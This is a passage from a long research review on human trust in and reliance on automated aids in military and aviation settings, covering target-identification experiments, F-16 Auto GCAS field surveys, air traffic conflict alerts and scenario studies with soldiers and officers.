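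People performed worse with an aid than without one when it put icons over houses, even if it made relatively few errors, but never when it left tanks unmarked. Those whose aid marked houses were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those whose aid left tanks unmarked, and twice as likely to click on something other than a tank. As the number of false icons increased, people accepted more of them, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. Yet the two groups trusted their aids about equally.

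The group with false icons also spent less time searching, and Monfort and colleagues suggest that people overwhelmed by the icons gave up. Some of the misses may instead have occurred because targets were rare. At 25% reliability, this group had only nine tanks to find, while the group with unmarked tanks had 36, and people tend to miss rare targets more often.

Trust was also a poor guide to behaviour in a recent study of professionals. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours, at the Army's aeromedical laboratory. In four trials of about five minutes, each aviator managed four tasks at once, such as tracking and communications, none of which involved identifying targets. The aviators could hand any of the tasks to automation that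 was 70% or 90% reliable.

The aviators used the two versions about equally (p > .10), and neither their general trust in automation nor their trust after each trial predicted how much they used it (p > .48). They were more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on when their workload was high. Using automation for an extra 10% of the time was associated with a task score about one point higher.

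With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability. The aviators may also have been unable to tell the 70% and 90% versions apart. If a function acts ten times in a trial, the 70% version has a 15% chance of making no more than one error, and the 90% version has a 26% chance of making at least two. Even aviators who noticed the difference might have been right to use both, if the 70% version still did better than a person handling four tasks at once.

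### The rifle-mounted friend identifier

Researchers at the University of Toronto and Defence Research and Development Canada studied an infantry version of IFF. The soldier's rifle carries an interrogator, and friendly soldiers wear transponders on their helmets. The aid labels a person "unknown" if the interrogator receives no reply.

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 participants do a simulated identification task with and without a target-identification aid. They varied the reliability of the aid's "unknown" reply and told half of the participants its current reliability. They measured reliance by how far each participant's response bias, or general willingness to shoot, shifted when the aid was available.

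Suppose that two-thirds of the targets that get an "unknown" reply are enemies and that both kinds of error are equally bad. The odds that such a target is an enemy are 2 to 1, so the soldier should hold fire only if what he sees is more than twice as likely with a friend as with an enemy. If four-fifths of the targets are enemies, it has to be more than four times as likely.

Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately than those who did not. Unlike in the aviator study, participants' trust in the aid correlated with their reliance on it, but their beliefs about its reliability did not. Correcting mistaken estimates may therefore not fully explain why disclosure helped.

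In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested ways to display the aid's reliability during the task. They compared a pie chart with a random mesh, and displays that combined the target's identity and the aid's reliability with displays that separated them. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the combined displays. They also told friend from enemy better with the mesh than with the pie chart, although in a second experiment, which used still scenes, the mesh helped only when the aid's reliability was low.

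Reiner and colleagues (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, tested 28 soldiers in an immersive simulation. The aid highlighted people without identifying them as friend or enemy, but in some conditions it was more likely to detect one than the other, so being highlighted was a clue to a person's identity. The aid helped soldiers detect targets, especially at night, and they identified highlighted targets more accurately than others. They adjusted their willingness to call a highlighted target hostile in the right direction for the aid's bias, but by less than they should have, a common pattern that psychologists call "sluggish beta".

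No such detector was ready for individual soldiers at the time. According to Motherboard's *can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*, the Toronto group deliberately tested people before the technology existed. This lets designers learn about problems early, but the errors in the simulation may differ from those of the eventual product.

### When disclosure did not help

*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), from the same Canadian defence laboratory, reports the clearest failure of disclosure. Bryant and Smith put staff, students and other volunteers at a simulated checkpoint and told them to shoot only enemies. In the first experiment, 24 people did the task without an aid, with a rifle light that turned blue for friends, and with a hand-held map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots.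 Both aids increased correct shots and reduced shots at friends. The statistics imply a partial η² of about 0.25 for the effect on shots at friends.

In the second experiment, another 24 people used only the map. In two of the four blocks of trials, it showed where friends had been ten seconds earlier. A friend walking at an ordinary pace would be about 14 metres from his dot. People still shot more than 90% of the enemies, but they shot many more friends (partial η² about 0.32). A warning about the delay made no detectable difference (p = .822).

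The comparison may underestimate how much such a warning can help. The block with the warning always came after the block without it, so people may already have noticed the delay. It is also hard to see how they could have used the information, since they knew that the dots were out of date but not where each friend had gone since, and the instructions urged them to stop enemies as quickly as possible because of a planned attack on an orphanage.

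Telling people about changes in an aid's response bias had mixed effects in a simulated search for underwater mines. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, the aid switched between a low and a high false-alarm rate while its overall reliability and sensitivity stayed constant. People who knew about the change trusted the aid more, although it was no better. They also kept their own response bias fairly steady, apparently making allowance for the extra false alarms, whereas the bias of uninformed people seemed to follow the aid's. But when the false-alarm rate was high, people distinguished mines from other objects less well than they did with no aid.

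A display can also give a fresh estimate for every target. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested this with 36 active-duty American soldiers and analysed data from 29. In virtual reality, a figure walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, wearing camouflage that blended a friendly and an enemy pattern. Sometimes the soldier saw only a box around the figure. At others, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed how likely the figure was to be an enemy.

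The estimates did not noticeably reduce errors overall, but they changed which errors the soldiers made with distant figures in unmixed camouflage. With the box alone, about 18% of "enemy" answers and 38% of "friendly" answers were wrong, so the soldiers were cautious about calling someone an enemy. With the dots, 33% of "enemy" answers were wrong, and the soldiers were much less cautious.

Gardony and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the aid when a target is hard to see. The soldiers seem to have relied on the aid most at long range, where its estimates were least accurate. That might still be sensible if their own eyesight was even less reliable there. The evidence is thin, because the range of plausible values for the box's effect just includes zero and a coding error delayed the distant figures by about a second.

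These results suggest that disclosing an aid's reliability works best when people learn how likely a particular reply is to be right and can weigh it against what they see. People given the figure for the rifle's "unknown" reply could do both. The warning about the map didn't allow either, and the explanation in the Fort Sill studies told students why errors occurred but not how often. Even useful disclosure mostly changes how readily people shoot rather than how well they tell friends from enemies.

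### When misuse or disuse dominates

People tend to follow an aid too much when it answers first and they can't see the target well. Competing tasks have a similar effect. The framework report describes a study of automated monitoring by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which people relied too heavily on the automation only when they also had to do two other tasks by hand.

Time pressure probably adds to this. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot who worked on aids for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, argued in 2004 that people given a computer's solution tend not to look for information that contradicts it, especially when time is short. The Fort Sill and tank experiments cannot test her claim, because neither set a time limit for answers.

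Disuse is more likely when people have already committed to an answer or have seen the aid fail. Expertise may also contribute. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports two civilian tasks, with non-experts judging art and professionals judging dermatology cases. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the non-experts adopted its answer 31% of the time and the professionals 10%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, the non-experts kept their answer 67% of the time and the professionals 85%. But the two groups did different tasks, so expertise may not be the cause.

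In the art task, people who did better against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct (r = −.42). Many of them were apparently sceptical of all the advice and could not tell which of it was misleading. An experiment that included only misleading advice would have made them look well calibrated.

It is unclear how danger changes the balance between overtrust and disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that disuse would be the bigger problem in combat, because highly motivated soldiers would do the work themselves, and they cited Gulf War soldiers who had turned their automated systems off. But in the same report they predicted that larger rewards and penalties would reduce disuse, so their framework does not give a firm prediction. The crew that shot down the Tornado deferred to the machine while believing that their lives were at stake.

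### What the designs leave out

Most participants in these experiments were not soldiers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that most studies of AI advice also used novices, and about a third simulated the AI. Monfort and colleagues argued that their task needed no military experience. That is reasonable for spotting a tank but less convincing for reliance, because an army can teach its crews how far to trust a system, as the US Army did with Patriot.

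Participants could not be killed, or kill anyone, by making a mistake, so the instructions may have determined much of the balance between shooting friends and missing enemies. Bryant and Smith added the orphanage story because people in their pilot studies had been so worried about shooting friends that they held back too much. With a different story, the same people might have shot fewer friends and missed more enemies.

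Targets were also far too common to be realistic. A soldier appeared on half of the Fort Sill slides, so if the 90% aid was equally accurate on slides with and without a soldier, about nine in ten of its "present" labels were right. If targets had been as rare as missiles were in 2003, almost all of its "present" labels would have been wrong.

The aids also erred much more often than a weapon in service should. If an aid errs once in 10,000 observations, a student who views 226 slides has about a 2% chance of seeing any error. Experimenters use error rates of 10% to 40% because they need enough errors to analyse, but participants who see that many errors learn to be suspicious. The experiments may therefore underestimate overtrust among crews who have never seen their system fail.

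## Field studies: when pilots and crews switch protection off

Students who rejected a good detector in the laboratory lost about 50 cents, but a fighter pilot who switches off a good safety system may die. F-16 pilots have had that choice since 2014, when the US Air Force began to install the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The system takes the controls when it predicts a crash and returns them once the aircraft is safe. It fires no weapons and uses no machine learning, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). But researchers questioned F-16 pilots about it over three years of daily service and recorded how their trust changed.

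The system is designed to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually after becoming disoriented or blacking out in a hard turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Earlier systems only gave a warning, which an unconscious pilot cannot act on. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, cite research that found a blackout in a hard turn incapacitates a pilot for 28 seconds.

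### Why the system waits until the last moment

Fabara's *Demonstration of how the Auto GCAS works* describes how an onboard computer continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile built from stored elevation data. Such designs usually predict where the aircraft would go if the recovery began immediately. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity). The pilot can stop the manoeuvre at any time.

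At constant speed, the height an aircraft loses during the pull-up is roughly

height lost = v² × (1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1) × g)

where v is the speed, γ the dive angle, n the strength of the pull (here 5) and g 9.8 metres per second squared. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 470 metres. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 180, so the recovery has to begin at about 650 metres, plus a safety margin. A system that acted two seconds earlier would take over at about 1,000 metres, when a pilot attacking a target on the ground may have good reason to keep going.

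To find out how long the system should wait, pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the resulting "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots would no longer find a recovery annoying and the last moment when a recovery can still clear the ground. The recovery also has to be aggressive, because a pilot who feels a gentle pull-up may conclude that it could have started later.

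The designers ranked their principles: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. It seems odd to put collisions last, but it makes sense if pilots can switch the system off:

share of crashes prevented = share of dangerous moments with the system on × share of crashes it prevents when on

Suppose a system that acts early prevents 99% of crashes when it is on, but pilots leave it on in only 70% of dangerous moments. It would prevent about 69% of crashes overall. A system that waits longer and prevents only 95% of crashes when it is on would prevent about 90% overall if pilots left it on in 95% of dangerous moments.

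The designers of Auto GCAS aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened before. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. That is strong evidence that the manoeuvre works once it starts. However, the requirements in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) rule out activation during landing or refuelling, at very low speed, and when a supporting subsystem has failed, so a pilot can crash with the system switched on and working as designed.

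### Three years of surveys and interviews

*Distrust of Automation* (2021), a slide presentation, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots to an automatic recovery system that had been in development since at least 1983. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots who had come to trust the system, mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also liked the chevrons, two arrows on the head-up display that move toward each other as the aircraft nears the point of automatic recovery. But test pilots had seen the system work many times, and most pilots had not.

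Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises a study of operational F-16 pilots that ran from 2015 to 2018.

| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery.

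In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them unsure of it. Some units flew with it off, and some switched it off for formation flights. Switching it off in formation may have been sensible, since an abrupt pull-up close to another aircraft is dangerous. Lyons gives no figure for how many pilots kept the system on, so we cannot tell from the study how common disuse was or how quickly it declined.

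Pilots excused some of the system's faults. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports that pilots interviewed in the first year kept a healthy scepticism but attributed faults to hardware problems. This resembles the laboratory finding that students forgave a detector's errors once they knew why it made them.

Stories of pilots the system had saved then spread through the squadrons. The turning point in the second year was a video of a student's rescue, which Lyons calls "kind of legendary". Trust rose even though pilots worried more and more about a new kind of nuisance activation. By the third year engineers had a fix on the way, and pilots could predict what the system would do.

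Judging by the activation rate, about two-thirds of pilots had apparently still never experienced an automatic recovery when trust became universal. They relied on other people's experience, training, and a related function that lets a disoriented pilot choose to start a recovery. Pilots used that function in training under their instructors' direction, so they knew what the manoeuvre felt like before they needed it.

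Very high trust may not be well calibrated. Ho and colleagues considered the pilots' trust broadly appropriate in the first year, and the test record suggests that many of the early doubters trusted the system too little. But a video of a save shows only that the system worked once. Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots who expected the system to save them might fly more aggressively, using the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could go. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons for strafing (firing at ground targets) in training and operations. This makes flying safer if pilots treat the chevrons as an extra warning, but not if they use them to pull up later than before. Recordings of how low pilots flew before and after the chevrons arrived could help researchers tell which is happening.

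The explanation that stories of saves increased trust comes mostly from the pilots. It is plausible, but over the same years training improved, pilots became more familiar with the system, and engineers, who were receiving the researchers' results, fixed technical problems. Nobody assigned some squadrons to see the video later than others for comparison. Survey responses also fell by nearly half. If sceptics were less willing to keep answering, average trust would have risen even if no pilot had changed their mind. Pilots may also have been reluctant to tell Air Force researchers that they switched off an Air Force safety system.

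### Counting the saves

The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Altunkaya and Özkol give eight pilots and seven aircraft up to 2019. The latest figure comes from a company that is selling the system to Israel for tens of millions of dollars, but the company has also counted fewer saves than the Air Force. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three incidents involving the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counted one.

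Investigators cannot measure the harm from disuse by counting saves alone. They would also need to count crashes in which the pilot had switched Auto GCAS off or overridden it, and to know how many hours pilots flew with it on and off. They would have to exclude aircraft that did not have it, such as the F-16V that Taiwan lost at sea in January 2026, when its fleet was still waiting for the system. After that crash, Taiwan's military wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster work on Auto GCAS. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that the two countries have been testing the new flight software since July.

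Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy plans to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers. Researchers could use the installation to collect better data. If squadrons receive Auto GCAS at different times, researchers could compare them, and a record of the switch position on each flight would be far more useful than another questionnaire.

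### Warnings that crews can silence

Auto GCAS acts without the pilot, but most protective systems on aircraft only warn or advise. *Safety vs. Security* (2019) tested what pilots do when such systems become unreliable. Thirty pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 flew a simulator while researchers attacked its collision-avoidance, ground-proximity warning and instrument landing systems. In 38% of cases, the pilots switched the attacked system off entirely.

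That figure does not measure the rate of disuse in service. The attacks made the systems misleading, so switching them off may have been right.

Helicopter and fighter crews face a harder version of this choice with their missile-warning receivers. Flares, like *Sheffield*'s chaff, soon run out if crews use them at every alarm. But if they mute the receiver, they may not notice a real missile. They could compromise by turning down the volume or waiting a moment to look for a smoke trail, but a missile fired from close by may leave no time to look.

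Reluctance to use automation can also be dangerous when false alarms do not explain it. *Distrust of Automation* cites a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed seven Marines and four Louisiana National Guardsmen as an example. Its slides do not establish why the crew was reluctant, so the crash is weak evidence about the causes of disuse.

### Do false alerts make controllers stop responding?

*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect in recordings from American air traffic control. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may soon come too close.

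The researchers examined radar tracks recorded around the time of 497 alerts in actual operations. For each alert, they checked whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course or height in response, how quickly the controller reacted, and whether the aircraft came closer together than the rules allow (a loss of separation). They found that 47% of the alerts were false. But facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation.

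This is better evidence about behaviour than a survey, because the controllers were doing their normal work and the radar recorded the result. It also conflicts with laboratory findings. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, student pilots did a tracking task that resembled flying while an alert helped them watch for other aircraft. When the alert was more prone to false alarms, they complied with it less and tracked better.

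The difference most likely arises because controllers do not depend on the alert. They watch the same aircraft on radar, and Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert came. The students had to take their attention off the tracking task to check for traffic, so ignoring a poor alert saved them effort. Controllers also have professional and legal reasons to respond to a possible collision, which students in an experiment lack.

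The controllers' early action also limits what the study can prove, because a controller who always resolves conflicts before an alert would appear responsive even with the alert disconnected. The data show that frequent false alerts did little detectable harm in these facilities, but they are weaker evidence that controllers still paid attention to the alerts. Facilities also differ in traffic and staff, and those with many false alerts may have had more experienced controllers, which could hide a cry-wolf effect.

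Some false-alert rates are far higher than 47%. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months. Experts classified all but two as false. Controllers who kept responding when about half of alerts were true might not when only about one in 150 is, but two true alerts are too few to measure a response rate reliably.

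Road tests of self-driving cars seem to support the cry-wolf explanation. In data from Google and Mercedes-Benz, *Autonomous Vehicles* found that drivers took over more often in months when the automation disengaged itself more often (r = 0.73). The paper interprets this as a loss of trust, but a month of difficult roads would increase both numbers even if trust stayed the same.

### Correct alerts that nobody needs

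An alert can be accurate and still useless. If a controller has already told one aircraft to climb, a conflict alert a few seconds later may be correct about the two aircraft's current paths but give the controller no useful information. Researchers who count only false alerts will miss this problem.

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, used how long alerts lasted, and whether and when controllers responded, to estimate how many were nuisances. They estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were nuisances in en-route centres and 44% in terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. For warnings that an aircraft was flying too low, the estimates were 91% in en-route centres and 61% in terminal facilities.

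The 62% is higher than the 47% of false alerts that Wickens and colleagues found, as expected if some nuisance alerts are correct. The difference between the two figures is not the share of correct but useless alerts, because the studies used different samples and methods. An estimate based on controllers' responses also can't be used to test for the cry-wolf effect, because the method could count a useful alert as a nuisance if controllers ignored it after they had stopped trusting the system.

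Better sensors or predictions can reduce false alerts, but they do not prevent alerts about conflicts the controller has already dealt with. To prevent those, the software needs data on what the controller has done, or it must wait long enough to detect whether the aircraft changes course. *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) recommended changes to both the alert algorithms and the way alerts appear.

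Auto GCAS avoids most unnecessary activations by waiting until after a pilot would normally have pulled up. It can wait because the terrain is fixed and mapped, and a recovery takes a predictable amount of time. Air-defence systems can copy this only in part, because a missile can manoeuvre and a battery that waits may have no time for a second shot if the first interceptor misses.

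## Scenario experiments with soldiers, officers and cadets

Researchers can't feed false targets to a missile battery in service to see whether its crew objects, so they simulate a military decision, offer advice from an AI or a human analyst, and record whether people take it. Several recent studies did this, mostly with military participants, and another asked officers what would make them trust a military AI. Participants generally seemed wary of the AI or unaffected by it, which is hard to reconcile with the Patriot shootdowns.

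### An aircraft quiz in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify it.

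In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was "extensively" tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

The main result is that people with an intermediate background in AI changed their answers after AI advice more often than those with the least or the most. Horowitz and Kahn measured background with a single score that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest score changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% as the score increased, then fell to 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

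The fall is less certain than the rise. These percentages come from a fitted curve:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289b − 1.547b²

Here b is the background score. The curve peaks at 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, but three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. The 16% figure is for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest actual score, 0.86, the formula gives about 19%. The unadjusted rates fit the theory better, because they peak near the average score of 0.22. Still, very few people were experts, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

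Some people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so switching is not the same as automation bias. An appendix has more direct evidence about calibration. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. This suggests that those with more AI background were better at telling good advice from bad, which matters more than how often they switched.

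### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. The researchers classified 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians' as algorithm aversion, and concluded that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

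That conclusion depends on how responses were coded. Participants counted as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. Those who kept their answer after correct advice counted as averse, apparently even if their answer already agreed with the advice. The paper's description is ambiguous, but the totals fit this reading. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should produce about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The paper's total is 516, which would be far lower if trials in which the cadet and machine already agreed had been excluded.

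A cadet who identified every aircraft correctly at first sight would score zero for automation bias and about 50% for algorithm aversion, because the advice is right about half the time. The reported aversion rates of 44.4% and 45.1% are close to that maximum. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer out of confidence rather than distrust, but many of these people probably had no advice to reject.

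The table gives a rough reconstruction, assuming that exactly half the advice was right and that first answers were as accurate as during practice (77% for cadets and 52% for civilians).

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with wrong advice | 258 | 796 |
| Wrong advice contradicted the first answer | 199 | 414 |
| Participant switched to the wrong answer | 20 (10%) | 143 (35%) |
| Trials with correct advice | 258 | 796 |
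| Correct advice contradicted the first answer | 59 | 382 |
| Participant switched to the correct answer | 29 (49%) | 78 (20%) |

*Percentages are shares of the trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer.*

On these assumptions, cadets accepted about half (49%) of the corrections they needed and resisted nine in ten of the bad ones. But the 49% depends heavily on how many of the cadets' trials had correct advice. It would be 66% if 270 did instead of 258, and 30% if 246 did. In the civilians' column, people seem to prefer wrong advice to right, but that oddity would disappear if their first answers were right about 65% of the time. The published totals therefore can't show which group was more averse, or whether either was averse at all, but a count of trials by first answer would.

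The finding about wrong advice is more robust. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the trials with wrong advice, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. These rates are about twice the headline rates because the denominator excludes trials with correct advice.

It is less clear whether cadets were better calibrated towards AI or just better at recognising aircraft. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a poor measure of skill. Cadets also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, so they may have been firmer in their views generally. The surveys were also three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in between.

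Cadets did seem to calibrate their trust to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of trials when it had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it had not, while civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper gives the cadets' overall switching rate as 6.5% in one place and 14% in another.

### Approving strikes in Israel

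The strongest evidence of aversion comes from two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. The researchers first built a replica of a real decision-support system, software that recommends targets for a person to accept or reject. According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

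This sample is much better than the others for questions about targeting, and the task is closer to the real one. Shereshevsky uses the result to criticise legal scholars who assume that people will approve whatever an AI recommends. He is right that many of them offer no evidence, though he also acknowledges that his own result comes from a single study with clear limits.

The comparison shows which source people prefer, but not whether they approve too many strikes. Suppose 60 of 100 proposed strikes are justified, and people approve 80 when the proposals come from human officers and 70 when they come from the machine. They are averse to the machine relative to the officers, yet they still approve at least ten of its unjustified strikes. "No automation bias" here means that people defer no more to the machine than to the officers, though they may check both carelessly.

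The closing of the gap is ambiguous too, because an explanation can raise trust even in an unreliable aid, as in the Fort Sill studies. Extra detail helps only if people also become better at refusing bad recommendations. The abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), does say that explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations". According to a reader's comment below it, participants received the explanatory data, three pieces of source information, in the second experiment. If the comparison is between the two experiments, other differences between them could have contributed to the result.

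The same reader lists vengefulness towards the adversary and conservative politics among the factors associated with higher approval. Decisions to strike evidently depend partly on factors that have little to do with trust in the source.

### Labels on a gunner's screen in Australia

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues studied software that labels people and objects in video. Trainee officers played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which someone appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone. The trainees either clicked to shoot or let the clip run. Mock AI labels were correct, wrong or absent.

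Labels made no significant difference for the first 54 trainees. The researchers suspected that the footage was so clear that nobody needed the labels, so they blurred it for another 27 trainees, but the labels still made no significant difference.

| | Correct label | Wrong label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions, clear footage | 78.6% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| Right decisions, blurred footage | 69.4% | 72.2% | 66.7% |

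The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. If each kind of label appeared in a third of the clips, there were 216 decisions per label in the clear footage and 108 in the blurred footage. In either round, correct labels could then have raised accuracy by about ten percentage points over wrong ones without the researchers detecting it.

Many trainees mistook one of the cameras, which had an unusual shape, for a weapon. For clear footage with a wrong label and military clothing, the estimated chance of a right decision in the statistical model was 94% when the person held a rifle and 32% when the person held that camera. Trainees shot most of the people holding it. Labels had no detectable effect in that series of clips either, though the trainees could have used some help.

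Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, suggest two reasons. The briefing had warned trainees that labels could be wrong, and people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool. Many trainees also said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. Dobos and colleagues conclude that under-reliance may be a real problem. In this experiment, however, wrong labels were as common as correct ones, so ignoring them all was sensible.

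### What officers say would earn their trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In October 2023, each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, such as precision, autonomy and regulation. This design, a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature changes the average rating.

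The largest number of civilian deaths lowered officers' trust by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the smallest. Maximum precision raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a mix of human and machine control, but officers also trusted manually operated systems less than mixed ones.

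These ratings are evidence about trust, not reliance, because the officers received no advice to follow or reject. They also knew the outcome of each system's use, whereas a Patriot operator has to decide before knowing the result. Someone who gives a low rating to a system that killed many civilians may be condemning that outcome more than predicting the system's future performance. Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the stress of a crisis.

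### Why accidents point to overtrust and experiments to aversion

The evidence conflicts partly because of how each kind is produced. Inquiries into shootdowns rarely include crews who caught the machine's error. The cadet study counts agreement as aversion, and both the aircraft and the Australian experiments used advice that was right only half the time. A cadet who is right 77% of the time does better without such advice, so ignoring it is not algorithm aversion as defined here. Participants could not have known exactly how accurate the advice was, but those who noticed several errors had good reason to doubt it. The main remaining evidence of aversion is the Israeli result, which shows aversion relative to human officers.

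Experience probably explains much of the remaining difference between Patriot crews and the participants in these experiments. The crews had trained on their system for months or years under instructors who told them to trust it, while the participants first saw the aid a few minutes before using it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one of varying accuracy. None of these five studies tested long exposure to a reliable aid.

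The order of events also differs. In the aircraft experiments people committed to an answer before the advice arrived, while a Patriot operator sees the label first. The Fort Sill experiments gave indirect evidence that the order matters. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Australian labels were on the screen before the trainees decided and still had no detectable effect. Perhaps it matters more that the trainees could see the person for themselves, while the operators who shot down the Tornado had to rely on a symbol and a missing IFF reply.

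These experiments have only partly tested time pressure. The aircraft experiments limited how long people had to identify each aircraft, and Horowitz and Kahn found that switching rose by about 3.5 percentage points in the harder rounds. But in those rounds people had less time and the aircraft was more heavily hidden, and the rounds always came last, so any of the three could explain the increase. Some Australian trainees complained that their clips felt too slow to create any urgency.

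The stakes may push decisions about strikes and missile warnings in opposite directions. An officer who refuses a proposed strike usually runs little immediate risk, while approving a bad one may kill civilians. A crew that disbelieves a missile warning may die. By the formula for the best criterion, the same person with the same trust in the machine should demand strong evidence before approving a strike and accept weaker evidence before acting on a warning. The Israeli experiments support the first prediction, since aversion grew with collateral damage. An experiment could test the second by varying whether the simulated threat is aimed at the participants.

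Attitudes are the weakest basis for predicting what a crew will do. The Army aviators' stated trust did not predict how much they used automation, and the officers in Lushenko's study might rely on a system they had rated poorly if they had eight seconds to decide and no other information.

A more decisive experiment would use trained crews and a replica of their own console. The machine would label several hundred tracks correctly before making a mistake. Some crews would see the label before forming a judgement and others afterwards. Some would have ten seconds to respond and others a minute. Crews would also need an independent way to check the label, because otherwise following it would not be evidence of overtrust.

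## Do learned classifiers make overreliance worse than rules did?

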